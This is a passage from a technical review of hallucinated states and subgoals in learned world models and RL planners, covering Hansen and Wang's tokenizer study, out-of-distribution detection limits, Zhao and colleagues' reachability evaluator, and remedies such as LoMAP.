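- *Scene-diverging hallucination*: the model predicts a physically implausible event, such as a ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

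These categories also include errors that are not hallucinated targets. For example, a model that ignores the action may predict a state that the agent could reach with a different move.

In Hansen and Wang's example of perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer reconstructs an unseen maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a training maze. They explain that the tokenizer maps unfamiliar structure to the closest familiar example. If training contains only a few mazes, the compressed frame needs only to identify which maze it is, and the decoder can store the walls in its own parameters. The training method may encourage this because it hides up to 90% of each frame and has the tokenizer fill in the hidden part, which is easier if the tokenizer has memorised the layout. The tokenizer may then have no distinct code for a new arrangement of walls.

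A planner that uses this reconstruction searches the wrong maze, so it may find a route through a real wall or overlook a real gap, even if every later planning step works correctly. An evaluator that receives the same compressed frame would also rely on the wrong walls, so it could accept an unreachable target.

### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang also developed three signals that indicate when the model is likely to be wrong. None of them needs labelled errors or extra training.

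The *tokenizer residual* measures how much a predicted frame ẑ changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes it again:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

*Flow instability* measures how much the predicted frame changes during the later denoising steps, which resembles the signal Aithal and colleagues used to detect impossible images. *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. All three measures rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the usual amount of motion in the scene.

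On about 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error of the predicted video, so clips with stronger warnings usually had larger errors. But all the clips came from the 200 training tasks, so this figure doesn't show how well the signals rank errors in a new environment.

Another test used AUROC to measure how well the signals identify tasks on which the model fails. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89 for tasks where the model ignored actions, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. For tasks where the predicted video was no better than a frozen frame, they scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but motion alone scored 0.93.

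The tokenizer residual averaged 3.86 on the unseen tasks and 1.33 on ten of the training tasks, but it could still miss some redrawn mazes. If the decoder cleanly draws a familiar maze, the encoder should map the picture back to almost the same code, so the residual would be small even though the walls are wrong.

### Results on unseen tasks

Hansen and Wang measured reconstruction quality in decibels (dB), where a 20 dB drop means that the mean squared error is 100 times as large. They compared their own tokenizer with four existing ones trained on far larger collections of data:

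| Tokenizer | Ten training tasks | Ten unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's, original | 38.3 dB | 17.3 dB |
| Same, after rebalanced training | 38.9 dB | 17.1 dB |
| Same, after finetuning on both sets of tasks | 39.7 dB | 38.0 dB |
| Wan 2.1 VAE | 36.5 dB | 36.6 dB |
| SD-VAE-MSE | 33.3 dB | 32.4 dB |
| Cosmos-CV8x8x8 | 32.8 dB | 32.7 dB |
| DC-AE-f32c32 | 31.5 dB | 32.2 dB |

The original tokenizer's 21 dB drop means that its typical pixel error rose from about 1% to about 14% of the full brightness range. None of the existing tokenizers lost as much as 1 dB on the unseen tasks, and two improved slightly.

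The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the dataset's frames, and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. To correct this imbalance, Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling all tasks equally often. Across the 200 training tasks, this improved reconstruction by 0.4 dB and predicted video by 0.9 dB, and all three warning signals fell. It didn't improve reconstruction on the unseen tasks, because reweighting the recordings can't add layouts they don't contain.

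New data from those tasks helped. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task with each of several methods and finetuned the model on them. Reconstruction rose to 34.7 dB with recordings of an inactive agent, 35.8 dB with random actions and 37.1 dB with human play. Both parts of the model had to be finetuned. When they finetuned only the dynamics model on random actions, it responded much more to actions, but reconstruction stayed at 17.2 dB and the predicted video was still 11 dB worse than a frozen frame.

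Better pictures did not always lead to better plans. Hansen and Wang had the model plan 32 steps ahead and scored its performance on the unseen tasks from 0 to 1:

| Data used for finetuning | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None (after rebalanced training) | 0.276 |
| No actions | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Trajectories chosen to raise the tokenizer residual | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
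| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Random behaviour without a model scored 0.118. Finetuning on idle or random recordings lowered the planning score even though it removed most of the reconstruction error. These recordings may not show the parts of the task that matter. The planner also starts its search from actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, so idle recordings may have taught that policy to suggest doing nothing. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

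Before finetuning, the rebalanced model scored 0.276 on the unseen tasks and 0.256 on the ten training tasks, even though its reconstructions were far worse on the unseen ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that large reconstruction errors don't always ruin a plan. Errors in the background may do little harm compared with an incorrectly reconstructed wall, which can block the only route.

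### Coverage or structure

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue", meaning that models fail where the training data contain too few examples of states and actions. Maps of four tasks show hallucinations concentrated at the edges of the region that the training data cover. The finetuning experiments are stronger evidence, because most of the reconstruction error disappeared when Hansen and Wang changed the data but kept the model's design.

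Hansen and Wang never varied their tokenizer's design, so those experiments don't show that the design is unimportant. The existing tokenizers differ from theirs in design as well as in training data. They store a grid of codes, each tied mainly to one part of the image, while each of the 64 codes in Hansen and Wang's tokenizer can depend on the whole frame. A tokenizer with local codes may be less likely to replace one entire maze with another, whatever data it was trained on.

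The claim also needs a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on where the model fails. If coverage means whatever data would have prevented the error, the claim could never be proved wrong. The simplest measure, the number of frames per task, was almost useless for identifying the tasks on which the model hallucinated, with AUROC scores of 0.60 and 0.53. Variety probably matters more than quantity, since a thousand frames of a swinging pendulum vary less than a thousand frames of an arcade game.

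The structural view rests on a proof in Soh and Lim's *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*. It shows that a continuous generator that covers separate groups of valid actions will sometimes produce actions between them, no matter how much data it is trained on. The proof assumes that the generator receives all the relevant information about the scene. In Hansen and Wang's maze example, the generator lacks some of that information because the tokenizer has already replaced the walls. Poor coverage can therefore cause a model to plan with the wrong walls, but even a generator with the right walls can sometimes draw a path through one because it is continuous.

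The two results are compatible because Hansen and Wang measured average errors, which can become very small while a few outputs remain impossible. In their experiments, the gap in coverage had a much larger effect than anything they could have attributed to continuity. However, they tested one model size in simulation and leave open whether the findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

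A generator needs information about the current maze to distinguish maze A from maze B. Data from a million other mazes wouldn't be enough, even if the generator also used discrete choices to avoid Soh and Lim's problem, so neither explanation accounts for the closed door.

Finetuning also requires the agent to have visited the new environment. Hansen and Wang needed 50 trajectories per task, followed by 50,000 training steps for the tokenizer and 30,000 for the dynamics model. This is practical for a robot that will work in the same building for years, but not for an agent that has to cross a new lava floor on its first attempt. Before that attempt, the designer can only train on a wider range of environments. Results from the existing tokenizers suggest that broad training can help a model reproduce new scenes much more accurately, but a model that reproduces every wall can still misjudge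 which cells the agent can reach.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If an agent could tell that a scene was unfamiliar, it could at least rely less on its model. An obvious way to detect unfamiliar scenes is to train a generative model on familiar inputs and flag any input to which it assigns a low probability. LEAP's penalty on improbable subgoals uses the same idea.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model's likelihoods can fail badly at identifying unfamiliar images. They trained three kinds of generative model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. All three assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the kind of image they had trained on. For one model, the difference averaged about 1.1 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image,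 or about 3,300 bits per image.

One explanation is that the most probable single input can be very unlike a typical one. If 3,072 numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, the probability density is highest where they are all zero, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihoods of new inputs are close to those typical of familiar data, and flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. This test caught several of the earlier failures, but not all.

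A better model of familiar data doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar data better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar numbers follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. It ranks a random familiar number as more probable than a random unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank them correctly 92% of the time, because it treats lower numbers as more probable. But nobody could know to shift the model to the left without knowing where the unfamiliar numbers were.

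*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a set of impossibility theorems about this difficulty. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family. This is impossible in general when the two kinds of data overlap, and it can be impossible even when they don't.

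Suppose that familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that a detector can flag either everything above a chosen threshold or everything below it. A detector that flags everything above 1 is perfect if all unfamiliar inputs are above 1, but it catches none of them if they are all below 0. As with the two mazes, the familiar data are the same in both cases, so no amount of familiar data can show which detector to choose.

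Detection is learnable in some restricted problems. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that when the two kinds of data don't overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A gridworld meets this condition, but this helps little in practice, because a floor of 100 cells, each with or without lava, has about 10³⁰ possible layouts. Detection is also learnable for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single detection method should be expected to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability, which makes detection learnable in several of the previously impossible cases, but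 it still can't be learned in some cases without overlap.

Larger models and more data help only slowly. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors don't have. Even with features from a very large image model, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult test. Detectors can also measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, but this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even for inputs unlike any in the data. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection got worse as the training set grew.

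Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs works best when they resemble those the model will later receive. It can also make the model worse at handling new versions of familiar things. In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained to be uncertain about outliers lost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images of the objects it was supposed to recognise. Such a loss is a serious problem for a planner, which needs to work on new floors as well as detect that they are new. A warning that the whole floor is unfamiliar also doesn't identify which cells are unreachable.

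Warnings about particular parts of a prediction would be more useful. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from any state the agent could reach next. The network distinguished large prediction errors from small ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in one navigation environment and 0.69 in another, but the world model had trained on both environments. The network also produces a correction, which reduced prediction errors by 6% and 3%. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that if an error turns the prediction into a different but valid future, no correction method can distinguish it from the truth.

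Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, report more encouraging results with a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Their video model estimates the probability that each small part of a predicted frame is accurate. They recorded 50 trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or attachments to the gripper. In the examples they show, the model assigned low confidence to the regions it predicted badly. In a separate example, it appropriately marked the area hidden behind the robot's arm as uncertain. But the confidence estimates are far from exact. On familiar types of scene, their correlation with the actual error was −0.37 for one version of the model and −0.17 for another.

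Mei and colleagues train some versions of the model with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 otherwise. The average score is lowest when q equals the true frequency, so training pushes q toward that frequency. For the closed door, a model would learn to give a probability of 0.3 if 30% of such doors in training led to rooms. Mei and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. In a new building where 80% of the doors led to rooms, the model would still give 0.3 unless it could observe some difference between that building and the ones in training.

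## Training an evaluator to reject unreachable targets

To decide which checkpoint to drop, a planner needs an estimate of whether the agent can reach a particular target from a particular state. Zhao and colleagues train a small neural network to provide this estimate and attach it to existing agents. The network learns from the agent's recorded moves and the generator's proposals, so the agent and the generator need almost no changes. Nobody has to label targets as reachable or unreachable. The method requires only a test of whether a state belongs to a target, which is a simple comparison in a gridworld.

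### Counting the moves to a target

The evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of moves until the agent first reaches target g from state s. Suppose a recorded move took the agent from s to s′. The evaluator then updates its estimate for s using its estimate for s′:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The value for s′ is known in two cases. If s′ belongs to g, D(s′, g) is 0, so the trip from s took one move. If the episode ended at s′ without reaching g, for instance because the agent stepped onto lava, D(s′, g) is infinite.

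For a reachable target, all the other estimates are based on the target's own estimate of zero. In a corridor of cells A, B and C, with C as the target, the move from B to C sets B's estimate to 1, and the move from A to B then sets A's to 2. For an unreachable target X, no recorded move ends in X, so nothing ever sets an estimate to zero. If the agent walks back and forth between A and B and both estimates start at 2, the updates produce 3 for A, 4 for B, 5 for A, 6 for B and so on. The estimates can't settle at finite values, because each would have to be one more than the other.

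The update uses only where the move led and what the agent's policy would do from there if g were its goal. The evaluator can therefore learn about any target from any recorded move, even if the agent wasn't heading for that target at the time. Its estimates change as the policy improves.

### A histogram of arrival times

The evaluator outputs a histogram of D with 16 bins, a design that Zhao and colleagues took from a reinforcement learning method called C51. Each of the first 15 bins represents a number of moves and holds the probability of arriving in exactly that many. The last bin holds the probability of arriving later or never. A histogram is more useful here than an average, because even a small chance of never arriving makes the average infinite.

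Suppose the histogram gives a probability of 0.6 to arriving in 3 moves, 0.3 to arriving in 6, and 0.1 to the last bin. Adding up the bins gives a feasibility of 0 within 2 moves, 0.6 within 5 and 0.9 within 8. The same network design works for Dyna, which needs only the first bin because it imagines single steps, and for Skipper, which allows up to 8 moves per checkpoint.

The histogram also gives the expected discount for a trip, which Skipper's planner uses to compare routes. The expected discount in this example is 0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.3 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.73, if γ = 0.95 and the last bin is treated as never arriving.

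Each update takes the histogram for s′, shifts it one bin to the right and moves the histogram for s towards the result. For an unreachable target, the probability drifts to the right until it collects in the last bin, which gives the highest possible estimate. However, a cell 20 moves away gets the same estimate as one that doesn't exist. This does little harm in Skipper, which deletes links longer than 8 moves anyway, but an agent with more distant subgoals would need more bins.

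### Why training on reached goals is not enough

The update raises the estimate for an unreachable target only if the evaluator trains on that target. Most agents train only on goals they have reached. According to a conference poster by Zhao and colleagues, this leads to false evaluations that more training can't fix.

Suppose a thin line of lava seals off cell X, and the agent has often reached the cells on the near side of the line in 4 or 5 moves. The network has never trained on X, so its estimate for X depends on how it generalises. Since X looks much like its neighbours, the estimate may well be about 5 moves. Further training improves the estimates for the neighbours, but nothing corrects the one for X.

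If trained on FUTURE pairs alone, a network could predict that every target is reachable and be wrong on its training data only about timing. EPISODE adds some targets that are currently unreachable, but only ones the agent visited in the same episode. In SwordShieldMonster, an episode that begins with the agent holding both items contains no states without them. Such episodes were common in these experiments because Zhao and colleagues sped up training by starting episodes from states all over the floor.

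Short episodes also cause the opposite error. A distant cell rarely appears in the same episode as the agent's current state, so the evaluator may wrongly judge it unreachable. Zhao and colleagues point out that the planner may then choose a riskier target, such as a hallucinated one with a better estimate.

### Adding the missing examples

To correct these errors, Zhao and colleagues add two sources of goals to the training data. In the first, GENERATE, the generator proposes a target from the state where a recorded move began, and the evaluator performs its usual update with that target as the goal. No move ends in an impossible target, so its estimated distance keeps growing, while the estimate for a reachable target settles at the right distance because some moves do end there.

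Zhao and colleagues generate these targets as they train the evaluator instead of storing them. This takes more computation, but the evaluator always trains on what the generator currently proposes, even as the generator changes.

They trace the idea to Erik Talvitie's 2014 paper *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, which introduced "hallucinated replay". This method adds a model's own samples to its training data so that the model learns to make sensible predictions even when its input is one of its own flawed predictions. Talvitie used the samples to improve the model itself, whereas GENERATE uses them to train a separate evaluator without correcting the generator's mistakes.

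The other source, PERTASK, pairs a recorded move with a state from any episode on the same floor. Suppose the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. PERTASK can pair a state in which the agent has only the sword with a target in which it has only the shield. The agent can't put down the sword, so the estimate for this pair grows. PERTASK also supplies distant reachable cells that never appear in the same short episode as the agent's current state.

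| Source of goals | What the evaluator learns from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EPISODE: the same episode | Accurate distances to nearby targets | Impossible states and most distant ones |
| PERTASK: any episode on the same floor | Which real states are currently unreachable, and distances to faraway cells | Impossible states |
| GENERATE: the generator's proposals | Which proposals are impossible, and some that are currently unreachable | Real states that the generator rarely proposes |

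The evaluator still needs training on many nearby targets, because these matter most to the agent's next choice. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw two thirds of the goals with EPISODE and one third with PERTASK, then give each goal a 1/4 chance of being replaced by a generated one. The resulting mixture is 50% EPISODE, 25% PERTASK and 25% GENERATE.

Permanently unreachable targets remain rare in this mixture. They made up about 3% of the generator's proposals in SwordShieldMonster, so they appear in fewer than 1% of all training pairs (0.25 × 0.03 = 0.75%). PERTASK adds many more targets that are currently unreachable. If states were spread evenly over the four combinations of items, 44% of PERTASK pairs, or 11% of the whole training set, would contain one. The evaluator should therefore learn to reject currently unreachable targets more easily than permanently unreachable ones.

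### What the agent does with the estimate

In Dyna, the agent generates a batch of imagined moves as large as each batch of real ones. It rejects an imagined next state as a target if the evaluator estimates less than a 5% chance that the state is one move away. The agent then sets the error for that update to zero, so the imagined state has no effect on the value estimates.

This threshold is lenient. In a deterministic gridworld, the true probability is either 0 or 1 once the agent has chosen an action, but Dyna rejects a state only when the evaluator's estimate is close to 0. Dyna would accept an impossible state if the evaluator estimated its probability at 10%.

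In Skipper, the evaluator corrects the estimated length and discount of each link in the graph, which should disconnect unreachable checkpoints. In LEAP, a chain with an unreachable subgoal gets a very long estimated distance, so the search no longer favours it. Neither method applies a cutoff on probability.

Evaluating a target takes one pass through a three-layer network. Handling a rejection may take more work, depending on the agent. Dyna can discard a whole batch of imagined steps and carry on, but an agent that needs a subgoal immediately must generate more candidates or explore at random.

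### Eight experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in eight experiments, each with 20 independent training runs. The agents trained on 50 fixed floors, and each training run in SwordShieldMonster lasted 1.5 million moves. Skipper and LEAP were then tested on new floors. Each test used 20 new floors at each of the four lava densities, for 80 episodes in total.

| Experiment | Effect of adding the evaluator |
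|---|---|
| Skipper in SwordShieldMonster | Fewer hallucinated subgoals of both kinds, better performance on new floors |
| LEAP in SwordShieldMonster (8-by-8 floors) | Fewer hallucinated subgoals of both kinds, better performance on new floors |
| Skipper on the lava floor | Fewer impossible subgoals, better performance on new floors |
| LEAP on the lava floor | Fewer impossible subgoals, and a larger gain on new floors than in SwordShieldMonster |
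| Dyna in SwordShieldMonster | More accurate values, better performance on the training floors |
| Dyna on the lava floor | More accurate values, better performance on the training floors |
| Targets that stand for several cells, in SwordShieldMonster | More accurate estimates for all three classes of target |
| Targets that stand for several cells, on the lava floor | More accurate estimates for reachable and permanently unreachable targets |

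The results improved for all three agents, which plan in very different ways. Zhao and colleagues show the size of the improvements only in graphs, and they describe the main ones as significant without giving percentages.

The best training data depended on the agent and the environment. Besides the standard mixture, Zhao and colleagues tried half EPISODE with half PERTASK, and half EPISODE with half GENERATE. For Skipper in SwordShieldMonster, adding PERTASK alone performed best on new floors, which makes sense because most of the difficulty there comes from currently unreachable targets. On the lava floor, where such targets don't exist, adding GENERATE alone performed best. Zhao and colleagues still chose the standard mixture as the default because it doesn't require a designer to know in advance which kind of hallucination an environment will produce.

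LEAP performed best in SwordShieldMonster with GENERATE, even though PERTASK reduced currently unreachable subgoals more. Zhao and colleagues think this is because GENERATE gave LEAP the most accurate distances to reachable subgoals. More accurate distances would help an agent plan even if its generator never hallucinated, so LEAP's improvement doesn't measure the benefit of rejecting hallucinations alone. The same is true of Skipper's improvement, because PERTASK also made Skipper's distance estimates for faraway cells more accurate.

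The comparison with Skipper mainly tests the new training data. The original Skipper already learned distances with a similar update and histogram, but it trained on pairs from EPISODE. It therefore failed because its evaluator had never been trained on the targets it needed to reject.

Dyna provides cleaner evidence about rejection because the evaluator only blocks updates there. Zhao and colleagues replaced Jafferjee and colleagues' oracle with a learned network and found a clear benefit. But they tested Dyna only on its training floors, because background planners generalise less well by design. The result therefore doesn't show whether the evaluator works on unfamiliar floors.

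### A trial on Atari games

Zhao and colleagues also attached the evaluator to DreamerV2, which learns from long imagined trajectories, and tested it on Atari video games. DreamerV2 represents each state as a list of continuous numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so the evaluator needs a rule for when two states are close enough to count as the same.

Ordinary distance works badly for this because some of the numbers vary much more than others. A difference of 1 is trivial in a number that usually varies by 10, but large in one that usually varies by 0.1. Zhao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for this variation. They also required the two states to have similar predicted values, rewards and discounts, so that the agent would treat them alike.

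When the evaluator rejects an imagined state, the agent stops using that state's value to train its estimates for earlier states. It can still learn from the trustworthy parts of the trajectory before and after the rejected state. If a state appears entirely unreachable from the real starting point, the agent also doesn't update that state's value.

After 100,000 interactions with the games, the gain over plain DreamerV2 was negligible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DreamerV2's state representations take much of the training to stabilise, so the evaluator was learning distances between them while they were still changing. They expect longer training to help but lacked the computing power to test this. Their explanation is plausible, since the agents in SwordShieldMonster trained for 15 times as many steps in a far simpler world.

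Impossible states may also not be what limits DreamerV2 on these games, or the rule for matching states may be too loose. An agent on the wrong side of a thin wall can look almost the same as one on the right side, and a loose rule would count the impossible state as reached. Atari doesn't provide the true distances between states, so Zhao and colleagues could only check the evaluator against the number of time steps separating states in a trajectory. The evaluator's estimates roughly converged to these numbers, but this doesn't show that it rejected the right states.

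### The evaluator on unfamiliar floors

On a new floor, the evaluator has no recorded moves to learn from. It has to apply what it learned on the 50 training floors, as the generator does, and it can fail for the same reasons.

Some of what the evaluator learns should transfer easily to new floors. An agent with the sword can't reach a state without it on any floor, and the evaluator can recognise this from the items alone. But whether lava seals off a cell depends on the whole layout, so the evaluator has to do something like a path search on a floor it has never seen. Its judgements of currently unreachable targets may therefore transfer better than its judgements of impossible ones.

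Zhao and colleagues expect PERTASK to help generalisation more than GENERATE, because on a new floor the generator may propose real states unlike those it proposed in training. GENERATE prepares the evaluator only for the generator's proposals on familiar floors.

The better performance of Skipper and LEAP on new floors suggests that the evaluator generalises to some extent, but this evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues report the evaluator's errors and the share of hallucinated subgoals during training, without separate error rates for new floors. Skipper also performed better on its training floors with the evaluator, so part of its advantage on new ones could come from having learned a better policy.

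Zhao also states that the methods don't apply when the environment's local rules change or are unknown. If lava became harmless, for example, the evaluator would still reject cells that the agent could now reach by walking across it.

### How errors by the generator and evaluator combine

An evaluator can be much less accurate on a new floor without anyone noticing, and the generator may get worse at the same time. Let b be the share of proposals that are unreachable, f the share of those that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and c the share of reachable proposals that it accepts. The share of accepted targets that are unreachable is then

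bf ÷ (bf + (1 − b)c)

Suppose 8% of proposals are bad, as in SwordShieldMonster, and the evaluator accepts 10% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. About 0.9% of accepted targets are then bad. If errors are independent, a graph of 24 checkpoints has about a 20% chance of containing at least one bad target, compared with 86% without an evaluator.

Now suppose that on an unfamiliar floor 40% of proposals are bad and the evaluator accepts half of them. About 26% of accepted targets are then bad, and a graph of 24 will almost certainly contain at least one. Apart from the 8%, these rates are invented, but they show how quickly the two kinds of error combine:

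| | Evaluator accepts 10% of bad targets | Evaluator accepts 50% of bad targets |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of proposals are bad | 0.9% of accepted targets are bad | 4.4% |
| 40% of proposals are bad | 6.6% | 26% |

The share of bad targets among those the agent pursues can be much higher than 0.9%, because planners favour targets whose distances the evaluator has underestimated.

The two kinds of error may occur together, as with the closed door that could lead to a room or a solid wall. The evaluator protects most when it uses information that the generator does not, such as the path between two states in Skipper.

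### Proposing again after a rejection

If the evaluator rejects a plan, the planner can generate another, but the evaluator may eventually accept an invalid one. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim derive limits on this risk for a planner that generates up to q plans and gives up if the evaluator accepts none.

Let ρ be the share of generated plans that are valid. The verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most ε and a valid one with probability at least c. Then

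probability of an invalid output ≤ qε(1 − ρ)

probability of giving up ≤ (1 − cρ)^q

A designer who wants to keep both probabilities small needs a number of attempts that satisfies both conditions, and there may not be one.

This is easy for individual checkpoints. If 92% of proposals are valid and the evaluator is the same as before (ε = 0.1, c = 0.95), a planner allowed three attempts has a 0.2% chance of giving up. The chance of an invalid output is at most 2.4%, and is actually about 0.9% because the planner rarely needs a second attempt.

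Valid proposals can be very rare when each proposal is a complete plan for a long task. Suppose only one in 1,000 is valid, and the designer wants at most a 5% chance of giving up and a 5% chance of an invalid output. With c = 0.95, the formula for giving up gives 3,152 attempts. To guarantee the limit on invalid outputs over that many attempts, the evaluator can accept at most about one invalid plan in 63,000. This bound is somewhat pessimistic, because an error rate of one in 20,000 would be enough if the rate were constant. Even so, few learned evaluators are likely to be that accurate.

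Soh and Lim prove that if the planner keeps sampling from the same distribution, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. They recommend using the verifier's feedback to improve later proposals, for instance by checking partial plans and abandoning every continuation of a bad one. If the share of valid plans started at one in 1,000 and doubled with each attempt, 11 attempts would be enough. The verifier could then accept up to 0.45% of invalid plans, nearly 300 times as many as before. Whether a real search can double the share each time depends on the task.

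Skipper already does something similar by evaluating the links between checkpoints before it looks for a route. Rejecting a bad link rules out every route that uses it, so the planner doesn't have to generate and reject those routes one at a time.

The bound is hard to apply to a learned evaluator because it assumes that the verifier is unlikely to accept any particular invalid plan, whatever the planner has tried before. A neural network usually gives the same output for the same input, so if it accepts an impossible checkpoint once, it will accept it every time, and ε for that checkpoint is 1. A low average error rate is enough when the planner draws fresh proposals at random, but not when it searches for proposals with high scores, as LEAP does. A search that uses the evaluator's feedback can find more valid plans, but it can also find invalid plans that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

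### The cost of rejecting reachable targets

A stricter evaluator accepts fewer unreachable targets but also rejects more reachable ones. These wrong rejections can do more harm in Skipper than in Dyna, because Dyna loses only one update and will have other chances to learn about the same state, while Skipper can lose a checkpoint it needs. If the only good route has five links and the evaluator wrongly rejects each with probability 5%, it keeps the whole route 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten links, it does so 60% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that there is no alternative route, so the odds would be better on an open floor than on one with a single gap in the lava.

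An agent can also lose important information by rejecting a target that the evaluator has judged correctly. Suppose a certain move on a slippery floor leads to a safe cell 97% of the time and into lava 3% of the time. The safe cell has a value of 0.9 and the lava has a value of −10, so the true value of the move is 0.97 × 0.9 − 0.03 × 10, or about 0.57. The evaluator correctly estimates a 3% chance of landing in the lava. Because this is below Dyna's 5% threshold, the agent discards every imagined fall but keeps the imagined successes. The agent still learns from real falls, but with equal numbers of real and imagined updates, its estimate would settle at about 0.73. Zhao and colleagues' gridworlds have no such chance events, so the problem doesn't arise in their experiments. In an environment with rare accidents, a fixed probability threshold would make the agent underestimate them.

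Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the evaluator rejects every candidate, the agent can generate new ones or explore more randomly. Generating new ones is usually safer on a floor where 40% of the cells contain lava, since a single random step can end the episode. But if the evaluator wrongly rejects the only gap in the lava, it will probably do so again in the next batch, and the agent will have to try a target that the evaluator has rejected.

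## Other remedies in diffusion planners and robots

Zhao and colleagues' evaluator rejects the generator's mistakes afterwards, without changing the generator itself. Other remedies limit what a planner can propose, correct a plan while the model is still generating it, rank finished plans, or change how an agent picks its subgoals. Nearly all of these remedies use recorded experience as a guide to what is possible, so they are least reliable in places and situations that the recordings don't cover.

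### Planning only over visited states

The most direct way to rule out impossible targets is to propose only states the agent has visited. Search on the Replay Buffer (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) does this by sampling states from the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. It uses a learned value function to estimate the number of moves between each pair of states. It then deletes links that seem too long and plans a route through the rest, as Skipper does with its checkpoints.

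Every waypoint was once a real observation, so none can show an agent inside a wall. But the distances between waypoints are estimates, and an underestimate can create a false shortcut. Remembered states can also be out of date. In SwordShieldMonster, the buffer would keep supplying states without the sword even when the agent already has it.

On a new floor, the planner has no usable waypoints until the agent has explored, because the states in its buffer come from other floors and would all be unreachable. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in unfamiliar houses, they first filled the buffer with observations from each house.

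### Pulling plans back towards recorded ones

Lee and Choi correct Diffuser's plans during denoising. Their method, LoMAP, adds four operations after a guided step:

1. It estimates the clean trajectory that the current noisy one will become.
2. It finds the recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate, using between 5 and 20 of them.
3. It adds noise to these neighbours until they are as noisy as the current plan.
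4. It fits a flat surface through the neighbours that captures 99% of their variation, and moves the plan to the nearest point on that surface.

In the large maze, a plan consists of 1,536 numbers, but 20 neighbours span at most 20 directions, so LoMAP turns the plan into something close to a blend of recorded trajectories. It needs no extra training, and Lee and Choi found that it works best in the middle and late stages of denoising.

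With 10 plans for each start-and-goal pair, unmodified Diffuser produced at least one plan through a wall for 50% of pairs. With 30 plans, it did so for 66%. LoMAP reduced these figures to 35% and 38%. LoMAP's figure rises by only three percentage points with three times as many plans, so the remaining crossings must be concentrated in certain pairs, as they were for unmodified Diffuser. Lee and Choi don't report what those pairs have in common.

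One possible cause is that averaging valid paths can produce an invalid one. If some neighbours pass a wall on the left and others on the right, their average runs through the wall, and the flat surface contains that average. Using only the most similar trajectories makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Other pairs may have no recorded trajectory nearby, in which case LoMAP pulls the plan towards paths that have little to do with it.

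Lee and Choi also tested a method that uses the positions of the walls to push plans away from them. With 30 plans, 61% of pairs still had crossings. They suggest that gradual pushes don't work well around irregular obstacles. A designer who knows where the walls are could discard every plan that crosses one, but an agent that learns from recordings usually has no such map.

LoMAP also made planned movements more realistic for the simulated robots that run or hop. The squared error between the planned next state and the simulator's fell by 8% to 39%, depending on the task. The largest gain in success came when Lee and Choi added LoMAP to Hierarchical Diffuser, where it corrects the subgoals. The average success rate rose from 55% to 87% over four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses one of two mazes.

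Lee and Choi acknowledge that keeping plans close to the recordings may prevent an agent from finding new behaviour. They tested LoMAP only in the environments the recordings came from, so their results don't show whether it helps in a new maze.

### Checking the first steps of a plan

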